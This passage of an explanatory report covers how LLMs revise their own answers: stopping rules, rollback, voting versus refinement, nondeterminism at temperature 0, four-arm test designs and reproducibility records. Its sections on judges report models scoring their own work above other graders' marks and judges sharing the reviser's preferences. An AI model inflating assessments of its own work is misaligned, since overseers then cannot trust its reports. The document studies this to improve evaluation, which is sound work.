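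A model can also stop too soon. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its answer and, if it judges it wrong, writes a note about the mistake and tries again. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all 300 of its answers correct and so never retried, although 120 were wrong or incomplete. The method looked efficient because it made only one attempt each time, which reporting accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

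Asking for several verdicts doesn't solve this. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight open models solved problems one step at a time and then judged their answers. If a model judged its answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. With a single verdict per round, the models spoiled 10.9% of their correct answers and fixed 6.2% of their wrong ones. The main problem was false alarms, as the models judged about a third of their correct answers to be wrong.

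Samanta and colleagues then collected nine verdicts per round and continued only if all nine were that the answer was wrong. This stricter rule left alone 94.6% of right answers at each check, but also most of the wrong ones. The models now spoiled 6.0% of right answers and fixed 3.5% of wrong ones. At these rates, as at the earlier ones, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 37% of the answers were right to begin with.

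### Stopping on an outside score

An external test makes the decision much easier. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models improve programs for up to ten passes. Each program received a score from 0 to 1 based on its speed and memory use, or 0 if it failed its tests. The system always kept the best program so far.

Let x be the best score so far, x′ the best score after one more pass, β the value of raising the score from 0 to 1, and c the cost of a pass. Another pass is worth running if

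β × (expected value of x′ − x) > c

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a pass cost about $0.01. If a perfect score is worth $0.50 more than a score of 0, the system should continue as long as the expected gain in score from another pass is more than 0.02.

In Hammar and colleagues' data, the expected gain shrank as the score rose, so the condition reduces to stopping once the score reaches a single threshold. The threshold is the same on every pass because a system that keeps its best program can never fall back below it. On 50 new tasks, this rule balanced quality and cost better than fixed limits of one to six passes, for all three models and all four values of β. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four passes, while the cost kept rising linearly.

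The result depends on having a score that reflects what the user wants. In this experiment, the score came from running the code. One could use a model's rating of its own essay in the same formula, but the experiment provides no evidence that this would work as well.

### Why the last version is a poor default

Returning the last version assumes that each pass improves on the one before. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tested this by refining advice for rice growers over ten rounds. The average rating from AI judges rose from 4.78 for the original to 6.21 in round 4, then fell to 5.18 in round 10. Crop scientists' ratings also rose and then fell, with an estimated peak between rounds 2 and 3. In *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025), which studies how web content influences AI search engines, an AI selector choosing among ten versions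 most often picked the fifth.

The last version can be the best. When Wu and colleagues had a judge compare versions of ten abstracts, the judge picked the last version every time. But if a system has kept its earlier versions, there is no downside to checking whether one of them is better.

Samanta and colleagues found that the way a loop ended was a good clue to whether its last answer deserved trust.

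| How the loop ended | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model judged its answer right | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| It judged the answer wrong but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| It reached the limit on passes | 77.4% | 5.4% |

They therefore returned to the first answer in the last two cases and kept the revised answer only in the first case. This reset, rather than the stricter agreement rule, turned the overall loss into a gain. The resulting system beat Self-Refine with every model except the smallest, Llama 3B. They chose the reset rule after seeing which endings caused the loss, apparently on the same six benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

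### Rollback in CyberCorrect

CyberCorrect can undo a single bad pass without discarding all the earlier ones. It stores each version in a buffer with its error score, which combines three checks:

- how much five fresh solutions to the problem disagree with each other (weight 0.40)
- the model's doubt about its least certain step (0.35)
- whether any step fails to follow from the one before (0.25)

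In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. GPT-4 added the two discounts and answered 35%. Only three of five fresh solutions agreed, the model's confidence in the doubtful step was 35 out of 100, and the logic check failed. The error score was 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.64. The system then prompted GPT-4 to apply the second discount to the reduced price, and GPT-4 reached the right answer, 32%.

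If a revision raises the error score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version and tries again from there. If the final answer goes back to what it was two passes earlier, the system treats this as a cycle and returns the version with the lowest error score. It runs at most three passes.

On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy was 79.8% with rollback and 77.1% without it. Rollback also cut the share of tasks with an "overshoot" from 15.6% to 8.2%. Wu, Liu and Shu define an overshoot as a rise of more than 0.1 in the system's own error score, so this figure doesn't count right answers that became wrong.

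Anyone copying the design should fix two details. The first check measures whether the five fresh solutions agree with each other but doesn't compare them with the answer under review, so five identical solutions that all contradict the answer would count as no disagreement. When the published pseudocode rolls back a revision, it restores the old text and score but not the error type and location, so the next repair instruction may describe a fault in the discarded version.

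### Another pass or a fresh attempt

CyberCorrect beat a majority vote, but it used 14.7 calls per task while the majority vote used five. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of calls, because extra attempts can raise accuracy without any revision.

Mirzaei made that comparison for Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism and revision, using 150 questions from each of two math tests. For each model, Mirzaei counted all the tokens it wrote, including the criticism, and estimated how accurate a majority vote over independent attempts would be with the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

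| Qwen2.5 model and test | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single attempt, despite using several times as many tokens. It lost to the vote mostly because the vote improved accuracy with the same number of tokens. The gap between Self-Refine and the vote was statistically significant in three rows, including both rows for the 7B model. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some long solutions, which hurts a single chain more than a vote. On the questions that every method finished, the 7B model's gap on MATH-500 shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant.

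Other work on self-revision has found similar results. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that one to three rounds of self-refinement brought small gains for the number of tokens used, mainly in mid-range models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found no further benefit after the first revision.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested five larger open models on competition math and graduate-level science, comparing three, six or nine successive attempts with the same number of independent ones. Successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six successive attempts scored 76.7% and six independent ones scored 30.0%.

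Several differences could explain this. Sharma and Chopra took a vote over all the successive answers instead of keeping the last one, which protects against a bad final pass. They also limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME. A successive attempt can continue unfinished work, whereas an independent one has to start again, so the limit probably accounts for much of the gap. They matched the token limits rather than the tokens used. Some of the smaller wins are also fragile, because one AIME question is worth 3.3 points and the paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-20B with six successive attempts on AIME 2025, one table gives 60.0%, but the best result in another is 50.0%.

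*Contextual Drag* (2026) also tested GPT-OSS-20B and found that its accuracy fell gradually with repeated refinement but rose steadily with majority voting. Mistakes in earlier drafts made the same errors more likely in later drafts.

Voting amplifies whatever answer the model usually gives, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose each attempt is right 60% of the time and all the wrong attempts give the same answer. A vote over seven attempts is then right 71% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 29% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the same weakness when attempts share errors. In its model, voting beat one long attempt with the same budget when the correlation between errors was 0 or 0.2, and lost when it was 0.5 or 0.8.

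For questions with a short answer and no outside check, a vote over fresh attempts is a better default than revision. It is also faster, since the attempts can run at the same time. Voting doesn't work for an essay or a report, because no two attempts are identical and so there are no matching answers to count. Revision makes more sense there, and wherever a test or a reader can identify a specific fault.

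Having a model choose among its own attempts tends to be less accurate than taking the most common answer. When Mirzaei gave models eight of their own solutions to choose from, the two smaller models' choices were 5 to 17 points less accurate than the most common answer. For the 7B model, the difference was two points or less and could have been chance. The 1.5B model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time.

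### A procedure for revising an answer

The procedure below keeps every version, lets the model leave the answer unchanged, and replaces the current best version only if the new one passes a test. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a similar rule for mathematical proofs, where a few bad revisions in a row can lead the search away from a proof that was nearly right.

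```
best = first answer
versions = [best]

if the policy for this kind of task is "don't revise":
    return best

repeat at most 3 times:
    new = revise(task, best, known faults in best)
    if new is "NO CHANGE" or new is already in versions:
        stop repeating
    add new to versions
    if new passes the acceptance test against best:
        best = new

save versions
return best
```

The acceptance test depends on the task and has to be written down before the first pass. A new program might have to pass every test that the old one passed and either pass another or run faster. A new draft of a report might have to keep every fact and hedge on the checklist from the first version, and a judge might have to prefer it whichever draft is shown first. Stroganov used this two-way comparison to check GPT-4o's supposed improvements and similar ones, and treated a verdict that changed with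 the order as a tie. If two versions tie, the older one should be kept.

If each version has a fixed score and a new version is accepted only when it scores strictly higher, the accepted versions can't form a cycle, because returning to an old version would mean accepting a lower score. A judge that compares two drafts at a time could still create a cycle by preferring B to A, C to B and then A to C, so the procedure also stops when an old version comes back.

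## Testing, scoring and reproducing systems that revise their answers

A model can return different texts for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, so an answer that changes after a revision pass might have changed anyway. Testers therefore have to start by measuring how much answers vary without revision.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same text

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

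A language model does a huge number of such sums for every token, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains how. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The programs that do the sums on the graphics chip, called kernels, divide the work differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. If a kernel receives the same batch twice, it returns exactly the same numbers. But users can't control which other requests share their batch, so the last digits of the results can vary from call to call.

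Some models also use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. In these models, other requests in the batch can affect which parts process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

These rounding differences usually leave the text unchanged because they are too small to affect which token is most likely. But they can decide between two tokens that are nearly tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again with the server batching them. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost completely after the first difference.

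Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Fixing the random seed makes the random draws repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but it doesn't control the order in which numbers are added, so the output can still vary between runs.

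Rounding may also explain why, at temperature 0, some of Wu and colleagues' abstracts changed again after a pass had returned them unchanged. In a chain of revisions, one different token in the first pass's output changes the input to every later pass.

### Measuring agreement between identical runs

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) introduced two measures of variation between runs. TARr@N (total agreement rate for raw responses) is the percentage of questions for which N runs return exactly the same text. TARa@N is the percentage for which they give the same final answer, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreement.

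Five models each answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by as much as 15 points between identical runs. Some of GPT-4o's worst results came on a set of 100 college math questions. Its ten outputs were not word-for-word identical for any question (a TARr@10 of 0%), and its ten final answers matched for only half of them (a TARa@10 of 50%). It answered 44 questions correctly in all ten runs, 12 in none and 44 in only some.

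These scores are now out of date, but the measures are still useful because they separate harmless rewording from a changed answer. Anyone reporting them should also state N, the number of runs, because full agreement becomes less likely as N grows. If each run has an independent 2% chance of departing from a model's usual answer, two runs will agree on about 96% of questions, but ten runs will all agree on only about 82%. Atil and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest and lowest accuracy across runs instead of a single figure.

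### How far the problem is solved in 2026

The main solution is *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them for the Feynman prompt, all 1,000 texts were identical. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, now offer modes based on this idea. A single setting turns it on in vLLM, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as in beta.

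The main drawback is speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the normal kernels and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. The slowdown can also affect other users whose requests are in the same batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed repeatable output. Turning on SGLang's deterministic mode cut the total speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

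Researchers are looking for faster methods, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists six approaches for text models. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at normal speed, rechecks it in batches of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant versions of three common operations were 2.12 to 5.61 times slower, so it avoids using such versions for most operations.

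The existing modes also work better for some models than for others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's raw next-token scores stayed bit-for-bit identical when the server handled the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test, as did one of the two SGLang configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of both programs failed some comparisons in all four kinds of test. Their own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

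Two of these tests are especially relevant to revision. A server generates the first answer one token at a time, but on the next pass it can read many of that answer's tokens at once. It may also reuse stored calculations from earlier in the conversation. Both can change the rounding. In vLLM's normal mode, Llama's scores when generating a text matched its scores when reading the same text in only 53 of 384 comparisons. But comparing scores is a much stricter test than comparing texts, because most tiny differences in the scores don't change any token.

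Even a perfect deterministic mode guarantees the same output only if the set-up stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can change the output, even under greedy decoding. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

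Someone running a well-supported open model on their own hardware can therefore remove most or all of this variation, although the model will run more slowly. Users of hosted commercial models usually can't control how the server batches requests, so they need to measure the variation instead.

### A test with four arms

A good test compares four ways of getting a second answer to the same questions. Each arm starts from the same saved first answers.

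| Arm | What the model receives | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original prompt, in a new conversation | Variation between identical calls |
| Repeat | The question, its first answer and the question again | The effect of a second turn with the first answer in view |
| Improve | The question, its first answer and "Improve this answer" | The added effect of asking for an improvement |
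| Improve or keep | The same, plus "If nothing needs changing, return the answer unchanged" | The effect of allowing no change |

The repeated-question control that He and colleagues ran on MathQA is an example of the second arm. All four arms should use the same model and settings and allow the same amount of reasoning. Mixing their calls together also helps, since server load and hidden updates could affect the arms differently if they ran one after another.

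Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, ran a comparison much like the last two arms. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML and then revised its output seven times. Kim used one prompt that only requested improvements and another that instructed the model to keep the existing HTML unless the image clearly supported a change. Kim scored each version from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference table and counted a drop of more than 0.10 as a severe loss.

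On FinTabNet, a set of financial tables, 17 of 476 tables had severe losses with the first prompt and four with the second, more cautious prompt. The cautious prompt didn't raise the average score. On OmniDocBench, a more varied set of documents, the numbers were six and two out of 272, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kim's study also shows why running the arms together matters. In an early experiment, the prompt asking for improvements lowered the average score by 0.0122. In two later runs, it hardly changed the average. Kim suggests that the provider may have used more than one serving system but couldn't confirm this.

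### What 6% and 15% show

In an invented example, a tester runs all four arms on 1,000 questions, and 800 of the first answers are right. Rerunning the prompt changes 6% of the answers, while asking the model to improve them changes 15%. The full results follow.

| Arm | Changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80.0% |
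| Repeat | 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 80.2% |
| Improve | 150 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 78.5% |
| Improve or keep | 70 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 81.5% |

In this example, the model changed 15% of its answers when asked to improve them, 6% on a rerun, and 2% in the "repeat" arm. The repeat arm is a better baseline than the rerun because the model can see its earlier answer, as it can in a revision, and this tends to hold it to that answer. A rerun starts without that answer. Compared with the repeat arm, the request to improve raised the rate of change by 13 points. The nine-point difference from the rerun therefore doesn't mean that random variation caused 60 of the 150 changes and the request caused the other 90.

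The two percentages also don't show whether the changes helped. Here, the request corrected 50 wrong answers but made 65 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell. If those numbers had been swapped, the same 15% of answers would have changed, but accuracy would have risen. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) therefore reports the share of answers that changed, the changes in each direction and the net benefit separately.

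Allowing the model to keep its answer reduced the correction rate from 25% to 17.5%, but it also reduced the corruption rate from 8.1% to 2.5%. As a result, revision raised overall accuracy instead of lowering it. Scoring the prompts only by the number of errors fixed would have ranked the better one lower.

The precision of the result depends on the number of questions and on how many of them changed in both the "rerun" and "improve" arms. Suppose 40 questions changed in both. Then 110 changed only in the "improve" arm and 20 only in the "rerun" arm, and the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from about 7 to 11 points. With 100 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 2 to 16 points. Running each arm several times would also show how much the 15% varies.

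For essays and reports, the tester has to decide what counts as a change before looking at the results. Checking a list of facts and hedges is more informative than comparing the exact texts (see "What many passes do to facts, hedges and details").

### Extra work and noisy marks

If a revision includes feedback, the test needs another control, because the extra time to work may help by itself. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote complete data science projects, including the code and a short paper, and all seven also acted as graders. The writers revised their projects twice using a grader's scores and comments and a report on whether the code ran.

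Alexander also had the writers revise twice without feedback and, in a separate test, gave them their full allowance of time and tool calls in one long session. The table shows the average final scores, in percent, from graders other than the writer.

| Writer | Revised with feedback | Revised without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | 92 | 90 |
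| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 78 | 85 |
| All seven models | 73 | 65 | 63 |

The second and third columns are needed to tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Opus 5.5 did about as well without feedback. GPT-6 Luna did much better with feedback than when revising alone, but only slightly better than in one long session. The average for the long session is low partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% there, compared with 45% after feedback.

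Inconsistent grading can also look like improvement. When the same grader scored the same project three times, its scores differed by almost four points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than that. In Kim's study, a judge that scored each table three times at temperature 0 gave the same score all three times in only 68.6% of cases. Testers who use an AI judge should therefore have it rescore some unchanged answers to measure how much its scores vary.

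### Which answer counts

A chain of revisions produces several answers, so the result can depend on which one the tester scores. Kim calculated several scores from the same eight versions of each table. The figures below are average changes in score from the first version, with scores ranging from 0 to 1.

| Version scored | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Judge's favorite, taking the earliest in a tie | −0.006 | +0.007 |
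| Judge's favorite, taking the latest in a tie | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Best according to the reference table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On FinTabNet, someone could report either a gain of 0.019 or a loss of 0.020 from the same outputs. The gain comes from comparing the best of eight versions with the first. Because the first is one of the eight, the best can never score below it, and even random changes would usually produce some gain. The comparison shows how much a perfect selector could gain, but picking the best version this way requires a reference table, which a deployed system doesn't have.

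Scoring the revised answer instead of the first can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A starts at 85% accuracy, and in one round of revision it corrects 10% of its wrong answers and makes 6% of its right answers wrong. Model B starts at 80%, and its rates are 30% and 4%. After that round, model A falls to 81.4% and model B rises to 82.8%.

| Answer counted | Model A | Model B | Higher |
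|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.0% | 80.0% | A |
| Last, after one pass | 81.4% | 82.8% | B |
| Best of the two | 86.5% | 86.0% | A |
| Long-run | 62.5% | 88.2% | B |

Model A is better for a system that answers once, and model B is better for one that always revises. The long-run figures are predictions from the formula c/(c + γ), which assumes constant rates, so a tester shouldn't present them as measured scores.

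The models' ranking also changed in Alexander's experiment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 65% on its first projects, behind GPT-6 Luna at 75% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 66%. After two rounds of feedback, DeepSeek had gained 25 points, GPT-6 Luna 13 and Gemini 11, which put DeepSeek slightly ahead of GPT-6 Luna and well ahead of Gemini.

In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), when a model kept refining its answers without a judge, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Reporting the scores of both the first and last answers lets readers see whether revision helped, whichever answer the headline figure uses.

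Evaluations of systems that combine several models should also report each model's own score. In *Speculative Refinement* (2026), one model drafted answers and another refined them. On a set of logic questions, the combination scored 80.4%, higher than the refiner working alone but lower than the unrefined drafts, which scored 82.8%. Comparing the combination only with the refiner would have made it look like an improvement.

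### When each turn adds information

The well-known paper *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how models handle instructions that arrive in pieces, rather than how they revise an answer when asked to improve it. The researchers split complete instructions and revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the first turn of one math problem gave only the question of how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns revealed that he could make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wanted 60, and that two melted every 15 minutes.

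"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six tasks, including code, database queries and math. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received the full instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on math. When the models received all the pieces together in one bulleted prompt, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so dividing the instruction into pieces can't by itself explain most of the loss.

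The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. Their results also varied much more, with the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile runs of the same instruction more than doubling on average. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points or more remained even with the temperature set to 0 for both the model and the simulated user.

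This differs from a request to improve an answer because each turn brings new facts. The model can't work out the right answer before it learns Jay's target or the melting rate, and it should usually change its answer when it learns them. In a test of revision without new information, the question is complete from the start and the correct answer never changes, so the 39% figure doesn't estimate the damage done by asking a model to improve its answer.

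In one of the extra experiments, which is closer to ordinary revision, Laban and colleagues repeated all the information in one message after the last piece and let the model try again. GPT-4o's average score across four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single prompt with no earlier conversation. The model had all the facts in both cases, so the earlier turns seem to have lowered its score. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

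### Oracle stopping overstates gains

Oracle stopping can make a useless method look effective because it ends revision after any correct answer, even a lucky one. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with four options. Its first guess is right 25% of the time. If the tester allows up to four more guesses and stops at the first correct one, accuracy rises to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, even though the model is still guessing at random.

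The same thing happens with a model that has some real ability. With oracle stopping and a constant correction rate c, accuracy after t passes is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − c)ᵗ

where p₀ is the starting accuracy. The corruption rate doesn't appear, because the model never revises a right answer. If p₀ is 0.80 and c is 0.20, accuracy after three passes is 89.8%. With a corruption rate of 0.10 and no oracle, the same model would fall to 71.2%. The tester would report a gain of almost ten points for a system that loses almost nine in use, a larger version of the contrast in GPT-4's math results.

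Oracle stopping can also make a drop in performance look smaller. Laban and colleagues ended each conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so later turns could not change that answer. This helped the models in the multi-turn condition, so the true drop may be larger than the one they reported.

Choosing a setting by looking at the test results is a milder version of the same mistake. Kim tried rules that accepted a new version only if the judge scored it higher by a certain margin. With a margin of 20 points out of 100, the average score on OmniDocBench rose by 0.0116. But Kim chose that margin after comparing the results of several, and so calls the gain exploratory. A fair test would choose the margin, the prompt and the number of passes using one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

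A system can stop revising a program once it passes its tests, if those tests will also be available in deployment. The final score should then come from different tests, because a program can pass the visible ones and still be wrong. For questions where no such check exists, the revision system shouldn't have access to the correct answers. Kim's software blocked access to the folders of reference tables during revision and logged no violations.

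### Judges that share the reviser's preferences

An AI judge can overstate a gain if it has the same biases as the revising model. Each pass may then move the text closer to what both models favor, raising the judge's scores even if the text would do no better with readers or on an independent test. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which self-refinement increased models' bias toward their own outputs in translation, constrained writing and reasoning.

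Kim's experiment, in which the same model produced and judged the tables, contains a clear example of shared taste. The reference tables placed section labels in ordinary cells, and the model's first version often did the same. The judge marked this as an error, and the model then turned the label into a heading across the whole table. The change made the table less like the reference, though it may be good web design.

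On smaller samples of the FinTabNet tables, versions chosen by other judges, GPT and Claude, also scored lower on average than the first versions. On 99 tables, the average drop in score was the same when the model received only a general request to improve instead of specific comments, so the judge's comments weren't the main cause of the drop.

Alexander found that models scored their own final projects about nine points higher, on average, than the other graders did. The differences between models were large.

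| Model | Its score for its own work, minus the other graders' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

Some of this apparent self-preference is general leniency. The models that gave themselves high marks also tended to give other models high marks, and the strictest graders were strict with themselves too. To isolate self-preference, a tester can subtract a grader's leniency toward other models' work from its leniency toward its own. If a grader scores its own work ten points above the other graders' average, and other models' work seven points above, only three points suggest self-preference.

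A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines the bias as how often a judge prefers its own answers minus how often they are better. A judge that prefers its own answers 70% of the time when they are better 62% of the time has a bias of eight percentage points. Calculating this bias requires a trustworthy measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other AI models to judge quality, but they could have biases of their own.

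Self-preference seems to depend on the task. The 2026 study that cites Xu and colleagues tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program could verify that the corrections were right. It found little or no self-preference. The risk is therefore probably greatest for essays, explanations and other work that can't be definitively checked.

Judges can also be biased against revised work. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt labelled the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen attempt number and low earlier score. Seven of the models gave lower ratings in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71, and the share of its ratings that reached the passing score of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up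 test, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to ignore the extra details reduced the effect on ratings.

The judge should receive only the task, the text and the scoring criteria, without version numbers or earlier scores. Planting known errors helps test whether the judge detects them. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only one, replacing the real data with simulated data, substantially affected the scores. A definite check, such as a program's tests or a known answer, should take priority over the judge's assessment.

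### What to record

Another person can repeat a test only if they know what the model received on every pass and how the tester chose the final answer. Small omissions can matter. For example, the wording of the vague prompt that Javaji and colleagues used for code is uncertain. Alexander sent requests only to fixed hosts, with automatic switching turned off, to remove another source of doubt, and published the replication files.

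A complete record includes:

- **Model version:** the exact name and date of the model, the provider that ran it and the dates of the calls. For a model on the tester's own hardware, this also means the software version, the number format, the type and number of chips, and whether a deterministic mode was on.
- **All prompts:** the full wording of the system prompt and of every request to answer, criticize, revise or judge.
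- **History shown:** which earlier questions, answers and comments the model received on each pass. Saving the complete input is the safest option.
- **Decoding settings:** the temperature, the seed, the limit on output length and the amount of reasoning allowed, along with any settings that the provider ignored.
- **Number of passes:** the maximum allowed and the number that each question used.
- **Stopping rule:** the exact condition and the information it relied on, including whether any part of the system had access to the correct answers.
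- **Every intermediate answer:** all versions in order, including those that failed, ran out of space or were unreadable.
- **Scoring:** which version counted, who or what judged it, and how often repeated scoring gave the same result.
- **Total cost:** the number of calls, the tokens read and written, the time and the money, including the cost of criticism, judging and discarded attempts.
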